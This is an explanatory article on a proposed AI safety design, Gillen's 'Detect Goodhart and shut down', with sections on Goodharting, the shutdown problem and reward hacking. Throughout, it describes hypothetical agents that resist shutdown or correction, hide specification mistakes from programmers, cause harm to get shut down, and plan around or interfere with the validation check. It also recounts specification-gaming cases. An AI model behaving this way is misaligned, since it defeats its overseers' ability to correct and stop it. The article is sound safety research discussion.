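# Agents designed to shut down when their goal is misspecified

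## Why an agent might need to doubt its own goal

A goal specification is the written goal that an artificial agent pursues, and it can differ from what the people who wrote it want. A capable agent with a faulty specification is in some ways worse than a clumsy one, because it is better at finding plans that fit the specification but not what people want. One proposed remedy is to make the goal conditional, so that the agent pursues the specification if it is correct and shuts down otherwise. The clearest version comes from Jeremy Gillen's *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (2025), a short post on the forum LessWrong that outlines an algorithm but reports no experiments. It combines ideas from decision theory and machine learning with the older AI safety question of how to build an agent that lets people switch it off.

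### World models, optimisers and expected utility

Gillen divides an advanced agent into two parts, a world model and an optimiser. The world model predicts what would happen if the agent carried out a particular plan. The optimiser searches for a plan that the world model predicts would achieve the goal. A traditional chess program has roughly this structure. One part computes which positions a sequence of moves leads to, and another searches for a sequence that ends in a win. Gillen considers the division an adequate approximation but acknowledges that it leaves things out, including whether the world model stays stable over time.

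In many learned systems, no such parts are visible. These systems consist of a policy, defined in Zhu's *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) as a mapping from the agent's task and its history of observations and actions to its next action. There is some theoretical reason to think that a competent policy contains a world model anyway. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that can pursue goals of up to *n* steps in sequence and whose chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. They proved that an observer can reconstruct, from the agent's choices alone, how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another. The observer gives the agent goals that can be met in either of two ways. The agent chooses, roughly, the one it is more likely to complete, and the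 observer can work out the probabilities from enough such choices. The reconstruction becomes more accurate as *n* grows or δ shrinks, but it fails for agents that care only about the immediate next step.

The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent observes in full, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents with a partial view. The theorem is also not enough for Gillen's design, which requires adding a new variable to the world model. The information may be recoverable from the agent's behaviour even if the agent has no separate component that an engineer could edit. Gillen accepts this in the discussion under the post, where he describes the scheme as a modification to an AI whose workings people already understand.

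Most plans have uncertain results, so an agent needs a way to compare them. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility of a plan is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the probability that the plan leads to that outcome. An expected utility maximiser picks the plan with the highest expected utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), this is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns how to choose means to one's ends.

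Suppose a household robot assigns a utility of 10 to "hot coffee on the desk" and 0 to "no coffee". Boiling the kettle works nine times in ten, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The vending machine down the corridor works three times in four, which gives 7.5, so the robot boils the kettle. If this plan would also scald the cat, its expected utility would still be 9, because the utility function doesn't include harm to the cat.

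### Goodharting, and why the extremes win

Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy for something valuable stops being a good proxy once people optimise for it. The LessWrong entry on *Goodhart's Law* illustrates it with the story of a Soviet factory that made more and tinier shoes because its overseers graded it on the number it made. For an artificial agent, the goal specification is the proxy, and Goodharting means satisfying the specification by exploiting the ways it differs from what the designers wanted.

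Gillen's example is the request "bring me some coffee", written as the goal that the user has hot coffee on the desk in five minutes. A person who hears the request fills in the unstated conditions without noticing. The optimiser has only the written goal and a very large space of plans, and nothing in the goal favours boiling the kettle. Taking a full cup out of a neighbour's hands would satisfy it. Ordering from twelve cafés at once, in case most are late, would too, and may well be more certain to succeed than boiling the kettle.

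This preference for excess is called edge instantiation. The solution that scores best tends to lie at a weird extreme of the possible solutions. The Alignment Forum article *Edge instantiation* explains why a yes-or-no goal doesn't prevent this, using the example of an agent that must fill a cauldron. The agent gets a utility of 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. No outcome can score above 1, but the agent can still raise the *probability* of scoring 1. If it builds copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron, in case one copy breaks down or somebody removes some water, the probability rises from 99.9% to 99.99%. This raises expected utility from 0.999 to 0.9999, so an agent that maximises expected utility will build the copies, however small the gain.

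Forbidding the particular excess does not help much either. An agent told to move no more than 50 kilograms of material can build subagents that move the rest. The article cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's explanation that when an optimiser maximises some features of a solution, it tends to push the unconstrained features to extreme values. In the coffee case, these would include noise, money and the number of delivery drivers.

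These arguments concern hypothetical agents, and the article describes the problem as hypothesised. But much weaker search procedures have produced surprising results in practice. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a 2002 case in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which mutates and selects designs, to evolve an oscillator circuit. One of the winning designs used the circuit board's tracks as a radio to pick up oscillating signals from nearby personal computers.

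Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort such failures into four types, of which Gillen has two mainly in mind:

- **Extremal Goodhart:** pushing the proxy to an extreme value leads into conditions where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds.
- **Causal Goodhart:** intervening to raise the proxy changes the causal path that tied it to the goal, as when someone picks a site for its wind and then builds enough windmills there to slow the wind down.

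*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a perfect specification for general-purpose AI is practically impossible, and that nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimisation starts to do damage. It recommends capping the optimisation. Gillen instead lets the optimiser run and inspects its output using a routine procedure from machine learning.

### Overfitting and validation sets

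Suppose a researcher has fifteen measurements of two quantities that follow a straight line, with some random error. She sets five aside and fits curves to the other ten. A polynomial with ten coefficients can pass through all ten points exactly, while a straight line misses each by a little. The polynomial fits these points better, but it is nearly worthless as a model because it also fits the random error, a problem statisticians call overfitting.

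She can detect this with the five points she put aside. The line misses them by about as much as it missed the first ten, while the polynomial is likely to miss some of them badly, because it can swing wildly between and beyond the points it was fitted to. The five points are a validation set. They are useful only because neither curve was fitted to them, which makes a good score on them evidence that a curve matches the real pattern. That evidence gets weaker as she reuses the points. If she tries a thousand curves and keeps whichever does best on the five points, she has in effect fitted to those points too, so practitioners often keep a further set that they use only once, at the end.

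In Gillen's analogy, the plan corresponds to the curve and the goal specification to the data. A plan that Goodharts satisfies every clause the optimiser was given but fails on what the designers wanted more broadly, much as the polynomial matches its ten points. If the designers hold some clauses back, they can check the finished plan against those. The analogy is less exact in practice, because a large data set has thousands of similar pieces and a researcher can spare some of them. A request for coffee does not, so somebody must first describe the wanted outcome in much more detail than the request does.

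### The shutdown problem

Finding a fault in the goal is of little use if the agent carries on regardless. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The household robot above gets a utility of 0 if somebody switches it off before the coffee arrives, so any plan that makes the off-switch less likely to work raises its expected utility. The robot can arrive at such a plan without a survival instinct. Soares and colleagues state more generally that an agent maximising almost any utility function has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown.

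The "almost any" claim is a strong one. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have many goals, and some of them, such as respect for human preferences, could outweigh the benefit of staying on. The agent might therefore accept shutdown even when staying on would help with one of its goals. This is a fair correction to the general claim, but it is less reassuring for agents with misspecified goals, where the worry is that the part about human preferences is missing or wrong.

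Soares and colleagues imagined an agent with a shutdown button and listed five properties its utility function should have. The agent should shut down when somebody presses the button, and it should have no incentive to prevent or cause the press. Any subagents or successors it builds should also obey the button. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its ordinary goal.

The obvious design uses the ordinary utility function if nobody presses the shutdown button and gives the agent a fixed amount of utility for shutting down if somebody does. Soares and colleagues proved that this can give the agent a reason to prevent a press if the amount is too low, or to cause one if it is too high. Suppose the ordinary plan is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and there is an even chance that somebody will. By giving up 1 unit of ordinary utility, the agent can either cut the chance of a press to 10%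 or raise it to 90%. If shutting down is worth 5, leaving the button alone yields 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, while interfering to prevent the press yields 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 5 = 8.6.

| Payoff for shutdown | Leave the button alone | Pay to prevent a press | Pay to cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | **8.6** | 5.4 |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 9.6 | **14.4** |

An agent that gets too little reward for being shut down will try to keep its shutdown button from being pressed, while one that gets too much will try to get it pressed. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that cannot reach the button itself might deliberately do something harmful so that its programmers press it.

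With these numbers, the agent leaves the button alone only if the payoff is between 7.75 and 10.25, and the range shrinks towards exactly 10 as interference gets easier. The right payoff also changes with the agent's circumstances. If the agent wins the lottery, it has more to lose from being shut down, so a payoff that was balanced before is now too low. Soares and colleagues tried a correction term that restores the balance for each action, found that it created new bad incentives, and left the problem open. Elliott Thornley later proved a related result from assumptions about preferences alone, which Thorstad sets out. Under those assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects if the button is not pressed to what it expects if it is pressed will reliably act to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will cause it.

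### An agent that stops without the button

In all these versions a human decides when the agent should stop, so someone has to notice a problem, judge it correctly and act. Conitzer doubts that people will do this reliably, since they may have trouble assessing an advanced system and may not want to give up its benefits. Gillen wants the agent itself to discover that its specification is faulty and stop, whether or not a person is ready to shut it down.

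Intelligence alone will not make an agent accept correction of a misspecified goal. Soares and colleagues explain why an agent may resist correction even when it understands that its designers meant something else. Let *U* be the agent's utility function and *U\** the one its programmers intended. The agent uses *U* to judge whether to let them replace *U* with *U\**, and by that standard the change is usually a bad idea. This gives the agent a reason to keep the programmers from discovering the mistake.

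Ordinary uncertainty about values is not enough either. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is instructed to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans but is unsure what satisfies them. Its programmers assume that they can always steer it by expressing displeasure. The agent starts learning whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resists when the programmers try to stop it from drugging people, because it is uncertain only about how to fulfil the instruction, not about whether the instruction was right. Soares and colleagues write that they would ideally want a system that "somehow understands that it may be flawed", and add that nobody is close to formalising such a system.

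Gillen addresses a small part of that wish. His conditional goal makes the agent's aim depend on whether the specification is correct, so evidence of a fault gives it a reason to stop. He describes the scheme as a narrower patch for Goodharting and does not claim that it makes the agent corrigible, Soares and colleagues' term for an agent that tolerates or assists correction from outside. An agent that has checked its specification and found it sound could still resist a human who disagrees. If carrying on is worth more to the agent than shutting down, it may also have the same reason to interfere with the check that the agent in the table above had to interfere with the button.

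## The design: a held-back check and a conditional goal

### Describing the same goal several times

A request for coffee is too short to split, so in *Detect Goodhart and shut down* the designers first describe what they want in several ways. Once the descriptions together specify the outcome more tightly than should be necessary, the designers set some of them aside.

Gillen suggests describing the outcome itself, the plans that the designers would expect to bring it about, and the consequences that should follow from it. His longer example is an agent that must copy a strawberry so exactly that the copy matches cell for cell, though not molecule for molecule. The designers might write down:

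- **Outcome:** how the copy looks to a camera from various angles; the approximate chemical make-up of every 0.01 cubic millimetres; the number, type and location of the cells; no difference between the world outside the room and how it would have been if the agent had done nothing.
- **Plan:** a limit on energy, thinking time or materials; no self-copying nanoscale machines; a rough resemblance to normal plans, according to some probabilistic model of what normal plans look like.
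- **Consequences:** how the two strawberries would compare under an electron microscope and in NMR spectroscopy, a method of chemical analysis; no effect on quantities outside the room, such as the world's population, or the biomass within 100 kilometres after 50 days and after 5,000.

He holds back one statement from each group: the one about cells, the ban on nanomachines and the one about outside quantities. These make up the validation goal, *q*. The other six make up the goal specification, *g*, which goes to the optimiser. The designers expect *g* to be enough by itself, but they aren't confident that it has no exploit a powerful optimiser could find.

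Gillen doesn't describe a plan that would fail this check, but an agent could purée some other strawberries and mould the purée, with a little chemical adjustment, into a strawberry-shaped paste with a convincing skin. The photographs match, and so does the chemistry of each small volume. Spectroscopy shows the similarities that the designers predicted. The electron microscope shows differences, which they also predicted, since the copy need not match at that scale. The work takes little energy, and moulding food is a normal thing to do. Read literally, all six statements in *g* hold, but the paste has no intact cells. It therefore fails the statement about cells, which the designers could hold back because they probably thought it was redundant once they had specified the chemistry.

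The statements about effort and normality serve a different purpose. In machine learning, a validation set only detects overfitting, and the usual way to reduce it is regularisation, which favours simpler models during fitting. Gillen names two counterparts for plans. Impact regularisation penalises side effects, and a quantiliser picks at random from the better plans in some ordinary distribution instead of taking the best one. A normality requirement inside *g* is similar in that it steers the optimiser away from strange plans before anyone checks them.

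The design assumes that the designers can express their statements in terms of the agent's world model. A learned world model has no labelled entry for "cell" or "the world outside this room", so somebody has to find whatever in it corresponds to those words. This problem is called ontology identification. Gillen sets it aside, though he does not think it trivial, and his LessWrong profile lists it as the subject of his current research.

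### Nine statements about coffee

The coffee example is simpler because *g* remains a single statement, that the user has hot coffee on the desk in five minutes. Gillen then lists nine statements for *q*. He doesn't check any plans against them, but the table below shows four checked by hand: boiling the kettle, taking a full cup from a neighbour, ordering from twelve cafés, and fetching a flask of still-hot coffee that the user filled at a café this morning and forgot in her bag.

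| Statement in *q* | Kettle | Flask | Neighbour's cup | Twelve cafés |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The building's energy, water and gas use stay within normal bounds | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| No loud noises in the house in the next five minutes | yes | yes | yes | unclear |
| The number of people in the house stays the same | yes | yes | yes | unclear |
| The plan doesn't change how many visitors the building can expect over the next week | yes | yes | unclear | no |
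| Electromagnetic radiation stays within roughly the same bounds | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Everyone in the vicinity spends roughly the same amount of money | yes | yes | yes | no |
| No action-relevant information leaves the building | yes | yes | unclear | no |
| The plan uses the kitchen kettle to boil the water | yes | no | no | no |
| The plan uses the coffee grounds in the cupboard | yes | no | no | no |

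A plan has to satisfy all of *q*, so a single "no" fails it. The kettle passes and the twelve cafés fail badly, as the designers would hope. The two plans in the middle are more awkward because one is a thoughtful way to save everybody five minutes and the other is theft, yet both clearly fail on the same two statements and no others. The neighbour's cup also has two doubtful entries, because the neighbour may come round to complain and she may learn something from the robot's visit.

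None of the nine statements mentions the cat that the household robot might scald, but a scalded cat would probably make a loud noise, which the check could detect. The check depends on this sort of luck because the people who write it can't list every harm. A plan that goes badly wrong will often disturb something they did list.

In the simple form of the scheme, the optimiser produces a plan for *g* and the designers check it against *q*. If the plan fails, they conclude that the goal is unsafe and rework it. Gillen calls this a convenient warning flag but concedes that it isn't foolproof. The designers have to write both lists with great care, and if they rework *g* after every failure until something passes, they have in effect trained on the validation set.

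### A planner that knows about the check

The more serious flaw appears when the planner has situational awareness, meaning it knows its plan will be checked. Gillen expects a clever planner to treat the check as an obstacle and look for a way past it. This would happen even if the planner didn't dislike being checked, because its goal is to get coffee on the desk and a plan the designers throw away won't achieve that.

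Suppose the café plan would succeed with probability 0.99 and the kettle plan with probability 0.9. A planner with no information about the check prefers the café plan, and the check catches it. If the planner does have that information, it predicts that the designers will reject the café plan as it stands, so that plan is now worth 0 and the kettle plan looks best at 0.9.

But the planner can also search for a café plan that fits the list. The robot could place the orders from the street, have the drivers meet it at the corner, and bill a stranger in another town. It could also boil the kitchen kettle and wet some grounds from the cupboard, since the list only requires the plan to use the kettle and the grounds. If a plan like this has a 95% chance of passing the check, it is worth 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94, which is more than the kettle plan is worth.

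The planner is now optimising for both *g* and the held-back statements *q*, so passing the check shows only that its plan fits both lists. The plan could again cause any harm that neither list mentions. If interfering with the check is easier than satisfying it, the planner has the same reason to interfere. Keeping *q* secret doesn't help much, because a planner that knows only that some check exists can still guess what people would put in it.

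### Goals that depend on a fact

The check is an obstacle because the planner's only goal is *g*. Gillen proposes changing the goal so that the agent needs the result of the check to determine what to pursue.

He calls the result a fact-conditional goal, a final goal whose content depends on how things are. One of his examples is "if God exists I want to obey God else maximize my own happiness". If God exists, someone with this goal wants to obey God for its own sake, not as a way of becoming happy, and happiness is no longer part of the goal. His other example, "if all swans are white then I want diamonds else knowledge", is deliberately arbitrary to show how flexible such goals are. An agent could have this goal even though nothing about swans makes diamonds more useful.

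A conditional goal fits within standard expected utility theory if the fact it depends on counts as part of the outcome. The value of diamonds depends on whether all swans are white, so the agent can't assign a utility to "I have diamonds" alone, but it can assign one to "I have diamonds and all swans are white". For example, that outcome and "I have knowledge and some swans are not white" could each be worth 1, and the two mismatched outcomes could be worth 0.

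An agent that has only seen European swans might be 90% sure that all swans are white. If it pursues diamonds without checking, its expected utility is 0.9, and if it pursues knowledge, 0.1. It could also travel to Australia, where there are black swans, and check first. It would then know which of the two it wants, so its expected utility is 1 minus the utility lost by making the trip. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as 0.1 to find out, even though it is already fairly confident. Decision theorists call this amount the value of information, and it gives an agent with a conditional goal a reason to investigate the condition.

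Gillen wraps the goal specification in a goal of the same form:

*u* = "*g* if *h*, else shutdown"

The correctness fact, *h*, is a variable in the agent's world model that stands for "*g* is correctly specified". When a reader asked in the comments how this translates into preferences over outcomes, Gillen replied that the description of an outcome has to include *h*. If it includes only whether the agent achieved *g* or shut down, it omits information the goal depends on, and the design no longer produces the behaviour he wants.

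Unlike the shutdown button, *u* doesn't require a person to act. The agent wants to shut down if *g* is faulty, just as the swan agent wants knowledge if there are black swans.

The swan comparison also points to a danger. An agent that found diamonds easier to get than knowledge might shoot the black swans, so Gillen wants *h* to behave like a fact that the agent can discover but not influence. In case that fails, he gives the shutdown branch a higher utility.

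### The algorithm

Gillen gives what he calls a semi-formalised version of the scheme. It has only a few parts:

| Symbol | What it is | What it takes in | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g* | the goal specification | – | – |
| *q* | the validation goal | – | – |
| shutdown | the goal of shutting down immediately | – | – |
| *p* | a plan | – | – |
| WM | the world model | a plan and a goal | true if the plan achieves the goal, otherwise false |
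| O | the optimiser | the world model and a goal | a plan that achieves the goal |
| *h* | a variable inside WM, "*g* is correctly specified" | evidence from one test | – |
| *u* | the wrapper goal, "*g* if *h*, else shutdown" | – | – |

O and WM accept any goal, including *q* and *u*, and the algorithm depends on this because it calls O on two different goals. It runs as follows:

1. The agent runs O(WM, *u*). This returns a plan for the wrapper goal, and the agent starts to carry it out.
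2. The plan begins by finding out about *h*, since what the agent should do next depends on it. The agent runs O(WM, *g*), which returns the plan that an optimiser would make if it cared only about *g*. It then passes this plan to the world model along with the validation goal. The whole expression is WM(O(WM, *g*), *q*), and it comes out true or false.
3. If it comes out true, the agent carries out the rest of its plan, which pursues *g*. If it comes out false, the agent pursues shutdown.

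In the coffee case, the robot starts with a plan to check its instructions and then act on the result. It works out what it would do if it cared only about having hot coffee on the desk in five minutes. Suppose it would order from twelve cafés. It predicts that those orders would lead people nearby to spend far more than usual. The statement about money therefore doesn't hold, and the robot switches itself off without ordering anything. If it had planned to use the kettle instead, all nine statements would have held and the robot would have made coffee.

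The check takes place entirely inside the world model. This is appealing partly because the agent can learn that it would have done something terrible without doing it, but it also means that the check can be no better than the agent's predictions. If WM leaves out the cost of twelve deliveries, the café plan passes. Gillen's rule for *h* is also counterfactual, since it depends on whether a plan would satisfy *q* if the optimiser produced it for *g* right now. A pass counts as evidence that *g* is correctly specified, and he wants no other evidence to change the agent's belief about this.

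Only one of the two calls to the optimiser, the one that plans for *u*, should have information about the check. It needs this information because running the check is the first step of its plan. If the planner for *g* had the information too, it would tailor its plan to pass the check, like the planner that sent its drivers to the corner. Gillen calls the absence of this information from the planner for *g* a load-bearing assumption of the scheme.

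One loose point in the formalism is that WM returns only true or false, but Gillen explains the test by the "information value" of learning *h*, which presupposes an agent that is unsure and weighs probabilities. The two can be reconciled, though he doesn't do so himself. While *h* is unknown, WM can't confirm that going straight for the coffee achieves *u*, because *u* requires shutdown if *h* is false. It also can't confirm that shutting down at once achieves *u*, because *h* might be true. A plan that first finds out whether *h* is true and then does whatever *u* requires will achieve *u* either way, so O can return only this kind of plan.

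The arithmetic with probabilities is the same as for the swans. A conclusive test is worth 0.2 to an agent that is 80% sure of *h* and values the right action at 1 and the wrong one at 0. An agent that is certain of *h* has no reason to run the test. The designers therefore have to give the agent some doubt about their specification, and Gillen doesn't say how much.

The agent tests a different plan from the one it carries out. The tested plan comes from O(WM, *g*) and is an example of what optimising for *g* leads to. If that plan passes, the agent continues with the plan it was already following, which came from O(WM, *u*). In simple cases, the rest of that plan may be effectively the same as the tested one. If the two differ, the pass is evidence about the goal specification, but nobody has checked the plan the agent is following.

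### Why the agent runs its own check

The designers could make the same calls to O and WM themselves and switch the agent off if the result was false. Gillen has the agent do this because he hopes to extend the scheme to agents that learn as they go. A robot might discover only halfway through making the coffee that its plan will break one of the held-back statements. A check that people ran at the start would miss this, but an agent that aims to shut down if its goal is faulty could still act on what it had learned.

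He gave another reason in the comments, replying to Steven Byrnes, who writes about the safety of future AI systems that work somewhat like brains. Byrnes had pointed to a loosely similar part of his own work, about what an AI should do when its preferences don't clearly cover a case. A simple monitor could notice such cases and shut the system down until the programmers have decided what to do. Alternatively, the agent itself could want to ask for clarification. Byrnes thought that this agent could apply its full intelligence to the task, but that a safeguard meant to protect people from a badly aimed motivation would then be part of the agent's motivation.

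Gillen claimed that his approach has the advantage of being reflectively stable, meaning that an agent able to rewrite itself would choose to keep its goal, whereas it wasn't clear that Byrnes's clarification-seeking agent would. The reasoning resembles Soares and colleagues' explanation of why an agent resists correction. An agent that judges its options by *u* would reject deleting "else shutdown", because it might then pursue *g* in a situation where *u* requires it to stop. The same tendency that makes a misspecified agent resist correction would help preserve the safeguard, but it would also preserve any mistake in *u*. If the designers install *u* wrongly, the agent has no separate part that would detect the error, so Byrnes's catch applies to Gillen's design as well.

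### Whether the check also blocks good ideas

Gillen wrote that he was posting the scheme because it was likely to have fatal flaws. Byrnes's main objection was about its usefulness more than its safety. People will want advanced AI to find solutions they would never have thought of, and in his view no principled distinction separates a clever unexpected solution from Goodharting. The plans have the same structure, and we choose the name based on whether we like the result. A system that reliably blocks one will therefore block the other. Byrnes called this an alignment tax, a loss of usefulness in exchange for safety, and allowed that it might be worth accepting.

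Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had noticed the same resemblance in *Specification gaming* (2020), which compares two examples. The first is Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised human experts and proved pivotal. The second is a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it earned the reward by flipping the block upside down without stacking anything. Krakovna and her colleagues place both on a single spectrum of unexpected solutions and write that they have no objective way to distinguish between them.

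Gillen replied that there is a principled distinction. A plan Goodharts if it exploits a difference between the goal specification and what people want, and anyone with further information about what they want can detect this. The validation goal supplies that information. As long as *q* contains only things the designers want, a surprising plan that gives them what they want will pass. He agreed that the tax applies if they add constraints beyond what they want.

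The Lego case supports him. Krakovna and colleagues mention that a fuller specification would have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top face of the blue block. Suppose the designers had held these two conditions back as *q*. The flipped block satisfies the reward but fails both conditions. An arm that stacked the blocks in a bizarre but effective way, perhaps by nudging the red one up a ramp, would have passed.

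Move 37 shows what goes wrong when *q* contains something else. A validation goal of "play the kind of move a strong human would play" would probably have rejected it. The designers expected the program to win with such moves, but they didn't want those moves for their own sake. Somebody who watches only the behaviour may find the flipped block and Move 37 equally strange, but can distinguish them after learning what the designers wanted. Krakovna and her colleagues similarly say that whether ingenuity produces a Move 37 or a flipped block depends on whether the specification is correct.

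Another reader defended the scheme on similar grounds, as a failsafe for an unnoticed error in the specification. People can welcome an unexpected solution and still be confident that it won't involve certain things. Someone who asks an AI to type out a program may not know how it will do the job, but can be fairly sure that a good solution won't cover the world outside the room with copies of the program.

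Byrnes then distinguished the cases more carefully. If people have a complete and correct specification, or can see and understand every plan before the agent acts on it, there is no problem to solve. Adding a statement only because it describes the solution they expect rules out unexpected solutions, but adding statements that seem redundant does no harm, and he called this good conservative design. He thought it better still to split the redundant statements into two groups, give the AI one group to plan with, and have any violation of the other trigger a shutdown.

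For this last arrangement, he required that a shutdown set off some institutional response, such as firing whoever wrote the faulty specification and starting the design again. His model was the physicist Richard Feynman's 1986 account of how NASA tested the Space Shuttle's software. An independent group took an adversarial attitude to the developers and tested the finished program as a customer would. When the group found an error, the organisation treated it as very serious and studied its origin to avoid similar ones in future. Without that last step, designers could patch *g* and run the agent again, and after enough patches they would have trained on the validation set, as Gillen had warned.

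Gillen agreed with this breakdown and admitted that his post had perhaps focused too much on writing down expected solutions. He defended some of those statements because an expectation about a plan can also be a real wish. For example, he both expects and wants coffee-making to be fairly quiet. If the agent's first plan for making coffee is very noisy, something in the goal specification has gone badly wrong and somebody should respond.

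They agree about redundant statements, but their original disagreement mostly remains. Byrnes's *The technical alignment problem* (2022, revised 2026) repeats that no principled distinction separates a clever solution from a loophole, and adds that "you can't get the former without the latter". One of its examples is a program that learned to survive at Tetris by pausing the game forever. This seems right about what an optimiser does with a written goal, since the same search finds both clever plans and loopholes. Gillen's distinction depends on information the optimiser doesn't have, which is what people want beyond what they wrote. The two positions are compatible, and how many ideas are lost to the check then depends on how well the designers can tell what they want from what they expect.

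The coffee list suggests that this is hard. The statements about the kettle and the cupboard are surely expectations, because hardly anyone cares which kettle boiled the water, so Gillen's own rule would exclude them. The forgotten flask then passes, as it should, but the neighbour's cup no longer clearly fails either. Only the two doubtful entries about visitors and information still count against it. To rule it out firmly, the designers would need a statement such as "nobody else loses their coffee". They certainly want that, but they would have to think of it in advance.

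## What "correctly specified" could mean

Adding "nobody else loses their coffee" to *q* would improve the check, but the designers would still have to decide what passing it should show. Gillen writes *h* as "*g* is correctly specified", and *Detect Goodhart and shut down* is consistent with three readings of that phrase.

On the plainest reading, *h* means that *g* matches what the designers want. Gillen also describes an agent that shuts down when it notices that its specification is "hackable". On that reading, *h* means that no plan can do better on *g* while doing worse on what the designers want. The algorithm tests only whether the optimiser's plan for *g* also satisfies *q*, which is a narrower condition.

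A goal can meet one of these conditions and fail another:

| Goal and situation | *g* matches the designers' wishes | *g* is unhackable | The plan made for *g* satisfies *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hot coffee on the desk in five minutes"; the best plan is to order from twelve cafés | no | no | no |
| The same goal on a public holiday, when the cafés are shut; the best plan is to boil the kettle | no | no | yes |
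| A complete description of what the user wants; the best plan is to fetch the forgotten flask | yes | yes | no |
| A goal that rates every plan equally | no | yes | depends on the plan |

The first two rows have the same goal and differ only in the date. The algorithm therefore tests *g* in combination with the optimiser, the world model, the held-back statements and the plans available that day. A weak optimiser whose search found no plans involving cafés would pass with the same goal on an ordinary Monday.

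This may still be the most useful of the three conditions, because the designers want to know whether they can safely let the agent act now, and a flaw that no available plan exploits does no harm today. They ultimately care about the first condition, but an agent could test it directly only if it had a reliable description of everything they want. In that case, they should make that description its goal instead of *g*.

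### What makes a goal hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the second reading an exact form. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that moves between states by taking actions and collects a reward at each step. The value of a policy, *J*(π), is the total reward that the agent can expect from following it, with later rewards usually counting for less. Two reward functions, such as a true one and a proxy, are hackable relative to an environment and a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

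*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

In other words, switching from one policy to the other is an improvement according to one reward function and a loss according to the other. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the reward functions are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If she rewards the robot only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which she would prefer. If she rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable. It ignores the kitchen, but a choice of rooms that scores higher on the proxy is never worth less to her.

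This second proxy is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Skalse and colleagues don't add chance to the example, but suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. The proxy gives them 1 and 0.9, while the owner values them at 1 and 1.9. The order is reversed, so the proxy is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in general. If two reward functions are unhackable on the set of all stationary policies, then either one of them is trivial or the two are equivalent. Stationary policies choose actions, possibly at random, based only on the current state. A trivial reward function gives every policy the same value, and equivalent reward functions rank all policies in the same order. In their abstract, Skalse and colleagues write that the pair can be unhackable only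 if one of them is constant. This leaves out the equivalent case, which matters here because it covers a perfect specification.

The reason is easiest to see for policies with memory, which can toss a coin at the start and stick with the result. Suppose two reward functions have the same best and worst policies, and rescale both so that these score 1 and 0. Now take a policy that scores 0.3 on the proxy and 0.7 on the true reward. A policy that tosses a fair coin to choose between the best and worst policies scores 0.5 on both. It therefore beats the other policy on the proxy but loses to it on the true reward, so the pair of reward functions is hackable. To avoid this, every policy has to get the same rescaled score on both, which makes the two reward functions equivalent. Policies without memory can't toss a coin once and stick with it, so Skalse and colleagues needed a longer argument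 for them, which uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state.

The result about unhackable proxies still holds when we consider only policies that already score well on the proxy, which is where a good optimiser will end up. Skalse and colleagues showed that it holds for the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best score, however small. It also holds for policies that are almost, but not quite, deterministic.

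### An agent that shuts down if its goal is hackable

Suppose the designers took the second reading literally and built an agent with the goal "*g* if *g* is unhackable, else shutdown". If the agent considers all stationary policies, *h* is true only if *g* ranks them exactly as the designers would or ranks them all equally. Hardly anybody expects a written goal to match the designers' ranking exactly, so an agent that knew the theorem could conclude that its goal was hackable and shut down without testing anything. The only imperfect goals it would pursue are those that rank all policies equally, which give it no reason to choose one policy over another.

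The answer changes if each plan's result is certain, as in Gillen's formalism, where the world model returns only true or false. Neither he nor Skalse and colleagues work through this case, but the definition is easy to apply. A goal *g* is hackable only if some unwanted plan satisfies it and some wanted plan fails it. The twelve-café plan is unwanted and satisfies the coffee goal. But if every plan the user wants gets her coffee, no wanted plan fails the goal. The coffee goal is then unhackable, even though the café and kettle plans both satisfy it and the optimiser can return either.

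The same goal is hackable when the agent weighs probabilities. The café plan is more likely to succeed than the kettle plan, so *g* ranks the café plan first, while the designers rank the kettle plan first. The literal condition is therefore too strict for an agent that weighs probabilities and too lax for one that treats every result as certain.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict". It counts reversals in both directions, including policies that score badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward. They note that a robot is unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so the existence of such a policy is no reason to worry about the dishwashing reward. They also stress that a hackable proxy does not necessarily lead to hacking. For future work, they suggest loosening the definition, either by counting a reversal only if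 the difference in true value exceeds some threshold or by considering how many policies the proxy puts in the wrong order.

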